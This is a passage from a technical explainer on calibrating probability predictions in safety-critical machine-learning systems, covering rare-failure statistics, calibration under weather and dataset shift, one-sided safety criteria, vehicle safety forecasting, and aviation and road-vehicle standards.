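The model is perfectly calibrated, because pedestrians appear in exactly 20% of the scenes where it predicts a probability of 0.2. Its errors at the two speeds cancel when the scenes are counted together, so it is calibrated even though its predictions imply only half of the actual harm. If all 200 pedestrians had been in low-speed scenes, the model would have been just as well calibrated, and the total harm would have been 200.

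The error can also lead to a wrong decision. Suppose braking hard at high speed always spares the pedestrian but causes an average harm of 25 from collisions with the cars behind. Under the model's estimate, the expected harm of not braking is 0.2 × 100 = 20, which is less than 25, so the car doesn't brake. The true expected harm is 40. Over the 500 high-speed scenes, not braking causes 20,000 units of harm, compared with 12,500 for braking.

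The car records its own speed, so its developers could check calibration separately at each speed. This is harder when the harm depends on something the car does not record.

### Which policies calibration can compare

Höltgen also explains why the ordinary definition of calibration is often enough. His example assigns a loss of 3 to getting wet and a loss of 1 to carrying an umbrella on a dry day, so one should carry it when the chance of rain is above 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25. Because these losses are the same every day, a threshold of 0.25 gives the lowest actual total loss of any threshold if the frequency of rain after each forecast matches the forecast probability.

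If strong wind made umbrellas useless, the losses would differ between windy and calm days, and the forecasts would have to be calibrated on each kind of day.

The result covers only policies that act on a threshold. Over ten days there are 2^10, or 1,024, ways to choose when to carry the umbrella, and the best is to carry it on exactly the days when it rains. Höltgen points out that to predict the total loss of every possible policy, every forecast would have to be 0 or 1 and correct. Calibration can therefore help a developer set a braking threshold, but it cannot show that a policy using more information would do no better.

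Some people may care less about total harm than about the worst outcome. If the probabilities match the frequencies at every level of harm, they also predict how many events of each severity will occur, so they can support other decision rules. Someone who wants above all to avoid getting wet should carry an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above zero. A car that followed the same rule would brake whenever the chance of a pedestrian was above zero.

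### Rare failures

These results concern the future cases in which people will use the system, but developers can check only past ones. Höltgen gives a bound on how misleading a sample can be. If a method's predictions are too low by an average of 0.2 across a population, at most 11% of samples of 200 cases would show an average error below 0.05. For samples of 500, at most 0.4% would. A few hundred cases are therefore usually enough to reveal a large average error, if they come from the same population as the future cases.

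Rare failures require far more cases. Suppose a system fails with probability p in each case, independently of the others. The chance of no failures in n cases is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value for which this chance is 5%, since any higher failure rate would make a clean record even less likely. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 10,000 cases without a failure, the failure rate could still be 3 in 10,000. A claim that the system fails once in a million cases needs about three million cases without a failure. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million.

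A system that only just meets the claim would probably not pass this test. If its true failure rate is exactly one in a million, it has a 5% chance of getting through three million cases without a failure. To have an even chance of passing, a system must fail no more than about once in 4.3 million cases.

The cases must also be independent. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces three million frames in 28 hours, but neighbouring frames show almost the same scene. If a car encounters ten separate situations an hour, it needs 300,000 hours, or 34 years of nonstop driving, to encounter three million.

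Errors in very small probabilities barely affect the usual measures of calibration. Suppose a model gives a collision a probability of one in a million in cases where the true probability is one in 10,000. The gap is about 0.0001, too small to show in an expected calibration error (ECE) rounded to three decimal places, but the expected harm is 100 times what one would calculate from the model's probability. Even a test set of 10,000 such cases has a 37% chance of containing no collisions.

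Developers can try to reach very low failure rates by combining components. If two detectors each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in a million. Checking each detector separately takes thousands of cases instead of millions. But suppose all the misses happen in fog, which affects 1% of pedestrians. Each detector then misses 10% of the pedestrians in fog. Even if the misses in fog are independent, both detectors miss 1% of those pedestrians, or one in 10,000 overall. The original estimate was 100 times too low because it assumed independence across all conditions, and checking each detector separately would not have revealed the error.

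### When conditions change

*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes another problem with fog. Weather persists for minutes and may be rare in the held-out pool, so the conditions a car faces are not a random draw from that pool. Suppose a model gives many scenes a 0.02 probability of containing a pedestrian, and 1% of those scenes are foggy. Pedestrians appear in 1.6% of the clear scenes and 40% of the foggy ones, so the overall frequency is about 2% and the model is calibrated on these scenes. But during ten minutes of fog, the car would be using probabilities that are 20 times too low.

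The pool in that example contains some fog, but distribution shift also includes conditions that the pool lacks entirely. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) published the first large study of calibration under shift, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*. They trained image networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and tested them on 80 distorted versions of the test images, made with 16 types of distortion, such as blur, at five intensities. The table gives the ECE of four methods, with the median and upper quartile taken over the distorted versions.

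| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling worked well on familiar images and mild distortions, but its error rose sharply as the distortions became stronger. Ensembles performed best under strong distortions. Ovadia and colleagues also tested predictions of advertisement clicks, simulating shift by replacing some input values with random ones. On that task, temperature scaling made the predictions slightly worse.

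In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared three recent image network designs with three older ones. On ordinary ImageNet images, the recent ones were underconfident. ConvNeXt, for example, was right 86.2% of the time and had an ECE of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer was right 81.8% of the time and had an ECE of 0.038. On ImageNet-V2, used as a real-world shift, the ECE of the recent networks fell by between 0.022 and 0.037, while that of the older ones rose by between 0.016 and 0.051.

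The improvement comes from two errors that offset each other. Suppose a network is right on 86% of familiar images, with an average confidence of 77%, and on 70% of harder images, with an average confidence of 67%. Its accuracy falls by more than its confidence, so the gap between them narrows from 9 percentage points to 3. If the developer had first recalibrated the network on familiar images, raising its confidence by 9 points, its confidence on the harder images would be 76%, which is 6 points above its accuracy. Recalibration would have doubled the gap and made the network overconfident.

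Hekler and colleagues saw this happen with EVA, one of the recent networks. At the two strongest levels of distortion, temperature scaling raised its ECE by 0.018 and 0.034, and every other recalibration method they tried also made its calibration worse. Not all of their ImageNet findings held for medical images. On four medical datasets, convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter across the whole image, were better calibrated than transformers, whether the designs were old or new.

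Real changes of equipment and place matter more to a hospital than artificial blur. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with such changes, including mammograms from a different scanner and tissue samples stained by a different method. The most effective adjustment for single models was to add unrelated photographs of textures to the held-out pool before recalibrating. About one for every ten images was enough. This reduced calibration error under shift but often increased it on familiar images.

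Averaging several models worked even better, and the best results came from ensembles of models that other developers had already trained on very large image collections. Adding the texture photographs often made calibration worse for these ensembles. Roschewitz and colleagues recommend recalibrating each member with ordinary temperature scaling before averaging their outputs.

The most discouraging recent results concern satellite images. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 networks, leaving each one unchanged and training only a small final component for each task. On two datasets of clear colour images, the networks developed for satellite or aerial images had an average ECE of 0.023, and those developed for ordinary photographs had 0.024. A developer who tested only on clear images would have seen almost no difference between the two groups. Under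 simulated cloud, the average rose to 0.44 for the satellite and aerial networks and 0.25 for the others.

Neither temperature scaling nor ensembles prevented the deterioration. A method based on a Gaussian process roughly halved the error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images. Referring low-confidence predictions to a person would not have helped either. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy fell to 15%, but the models remained so confident that such a rule would have referred almost none of their predictions. Lehmann and colleagues also examined 152 papers that presented models of this kind and found that none reported a measure of calibration.

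Calibration error varies similarly among road detectors. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.20 in clear weather and 0.28 in rain for Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions of the image and then classifies them. YOLO detectors, which do both in one step, had low calibration error in all the weather tested.

Good calibration on familiar images does not predict good calibration in new conditions, and the effect of recalibration depends on whether the model was initially overconfident or underconfident. Unlabelled images from the new conditions can reveal that the inputs have changed, but measuring how often pedestrians appear in them requires labels.

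### Errors on the safe side

So far an error in either direction has counted as miscalibration. In a safety-critical system it is usually worse to call a dangerous situation safe than to call a safe one dangerous. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022), a master's thesis from ETH Zurich, therefore replaces the equals sign in the definition of calibration. If f(X) is the predicted probability that a situation is safe, the model must satisfy

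P(safe | f(X) = p) ≥ p for every p.

Of the situations to which a model assigns a 0.8 probability of being safe, at least 80% must be safe. The model passes if 90% are safe and fails if 70% are.

A one-sided criterion, combined with Höltgen's result, can give an upper limit on harm. If the model predicts at least as many harmful events as actually occur at every level of harm, the total harm it predicts is at least as large as the actual total. The condition has to hold at every level, because the model that gives 0.2 to all 1,000 scenes satisfies the criterion when the scenes are counted together but predicts only half of the harm.

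Valentin does require separate checks on subgroups of the data. His main example is a system that estimates an aircraft's position on a runway from a camera image. For each probability p, the system outputs a range of positions that must contain the true position at least a fraction p of the time. An analyst tests this on all the images together, then within subgroups such as times of day. Some subgroups will fail by chance, so Valentin allows a tolerance of 10% and recommends about 10,000 images per subgroup. A perfectly calibrated model then fails less than 1% of the tests.

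That tolerance is too generous for rare failures. A range that should contain the aircraft's position 99.9% of the time would pass even if it did so only 90% of the time, which would leave the aircraft outside the range 100 times as often as expected. Narrowing the tolerance to 0.1% would require far more images.

A one-sided criterion also accepts useless models. A model that gives every situation a zero probability of being safe always meets it, as does a model that outputs the whole runway as its range. Developers therefore need a further requirement, such as a limit on the width of the ranges or on the number of false alarms.

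Errors on the cautious side can do harm, as a case from British medicine shows. In 2019 Ben Van Calster and colleagues described two scores that predict a patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. In a study of two million patients, one score, QRISK2, was well calibrated, while an adapted version of the older Framingham score overestimated the risk. The two were almost equally good at ranking patients. With the usual treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would have selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and the Framingham version 206. A one-sided criterion would not count the Framingham version's overestimates as errors, but a doctor who relied on them would have offered treatment to almost twice as many men as a doctor using QRISK2.

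### Predicting whether a vehicle will stay safe

In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) tested calibrated safety predictions on three machines that steer by camera images. A simulated racing car was safe while it stayed on the track, a simulated cart balancing a pole was safe while the pole leaned by no more than six degrees, and a Donkey Car, a small physical vehicle, was safe while it kept to the right-hand lane.

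A network used the most recent images to predict the probability that the machine would be safe a fixed number of frames later. The researchers built eight versions. Some predicted safety directly from past images, while others first forecast the future and then classified it as safe or unsafe. For the racing car, they used 240,000 samples for training and 60,000 each for recalibration, for calculating error bounds and for the final test. They tried seven recalibration methods, including temperature scaling and isotonic regression, and kept the one with the lowest ECE.

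The table shows the longest forecast for each machine. Each ECE entry gives the median of the eight versions, with the lowest and highest in brackets. The last column comes from versions that answered only "safe" or "unsafe".

| Machine | Frames ahead | ECE before recalibration | ECE after recalibration | Unsafe cases called safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 180 | 0.166 (0.004–0.547) | 0.013 (0.000–0.047) | 34–54% |
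| Cart and pole | 30 | 0.361 (0.083–0.739) | 0.012 (0.006–0.142) | 28–46% |
| Donkey Car | 90 | 0.256 (0.203–0.334) | 0.108 (0.032–0.235) | 37–48% |

Recalibration removed most of the error in the two simulations but left much more of it in the physical car. Part of the original error may have come from the training data, in which the researchers had balanced safe and unsafe cases. If 90% of real cases are safe, a situation that is safe with probability 0.9 would have a probability of only 0.5 in the balanced data. Recalibrating on data with the natural proportions of safe and unsafe cases can correct this.

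The last column shows why Mao and colleagues prefer probabilities to plain answers for long forecasts. The versions that output only "safe" or "unsafe" misclassified at least a quarter of the unsafe cases as safe. With a calibrated probability, an engineer can set a stricter rule, such as slowing down whenever the chance of leaving the track exceeds 5%. The rule will cause more needless slowing, but the engineer can estimate how much.

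The researchers also used conformal prediction to calculate a bound on the calibration error in each bin of predictions, aiming for bounds that hold 95% of the time. On test data, they held 96% of the time for each simulation and 99% for the Donkey Car. The bounds averaged 0.092 for the racing car, 0.041 for the cart and 0.063 for the Donkey Car. If the Donkey Car's predicted chance of staying safe is 0.95, a bound of 0.063 puts the average chance for such predictions between about 0.89 and 1, so the risk of leaving the lane could be anything from zero to 11%. That may be precise enough to decide when to slow down, but it is far too imprecise to support a claim of one failure in a million.

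The bounds also depend on new cases resembling the old ones. To test what happens when they don't, the researchers hand-labelled 500 strongly shifted images for the part of the system that classifies the state in an image as safe or unsafe. It misclassified 0.4% of unsafe states as safe on normal images of the racing car, and 53% on the shifted images.

They then adapted the network during use, without labels, by adjusting it until it gave consistent and confident answers for altered copies of the same image. This reduced the 53% error rate to 7%. For the cart, the rate fell only from 22% to 17%, and for the Donkey Car from 18% to 9%. These rates are for yes-or-no answers, so they do not show that the adapted network's probabilities are calibrated. Adjusting the network to be more confident could easily make those probabilities too extreme.

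Mao and colleagues mainly used simulations because the method needs many examples of unsafe behaviour, which real driving data rarely contain. Even for the Donkey Car, people had to label more than 10,000 images. Researchers could not collect such examples with a larger vehicle by repeatedly driving it out of its lane on a public road.

### Standards and regulators

Regulators began to address these problems before researchers had agreed on solutions. According to Valentin, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a plan in 2020 that projected approval of pilot-assistance systems by 2025 and autonomous commercial flights by 2035. Its first guidance for machine learning followed in 2021 and applied to Level 1, the lowest level of automation. The guidance had four main parts: an analysis of whether the system is trustworthy, assurance of the training process and data, explainability,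 and measures to reduce the remaining risk.

In 2022, the US Federal Aviation Administration published a report on landing small aircraft with a neural network and a single camera. The report examined both the network's position estimates and its estimates of its own uncertainty. Valentin concluded at the time that it was unclear which methods were both strict enough for fields such as aviation and practical to use.

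In 2024, EASA extended its guidance to Level 2, in which people and machines work as a team. The same year, DIN published DIN SPEC 92005, a German specification on quantifying uncertainty in machine learning, and ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification on artificial intelligence and safety in road vehicles.

Carmakers had published their own principles in 2019 in *Safety first for automated driving*, a joint report by eleven companies. It lists probabilistic predictions among the difficulties that deep learning brings to a driving system. One of its twelve principles is to specify and verify the operational design domain, the conditions in which a vehicle is meant to work. A manufacturer could use this specification to keep a vehicle within the conditions in which engineers have checked the calibration of its predictions.

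Valentin doubts that a written description can be precise enough for this. A specification for runway images might require a clear sky, an altitude between 300 and 3,000 feet, and a time at least 20 minutes from dusk or dawn. Someone could always add another condition, and no finite training pool covers every image that meets all the conditions. Deciding which departures from the training data matter is equally hard. An eagle in the corner of a runway image may be unlike anything in the pool without affecting the prediction.
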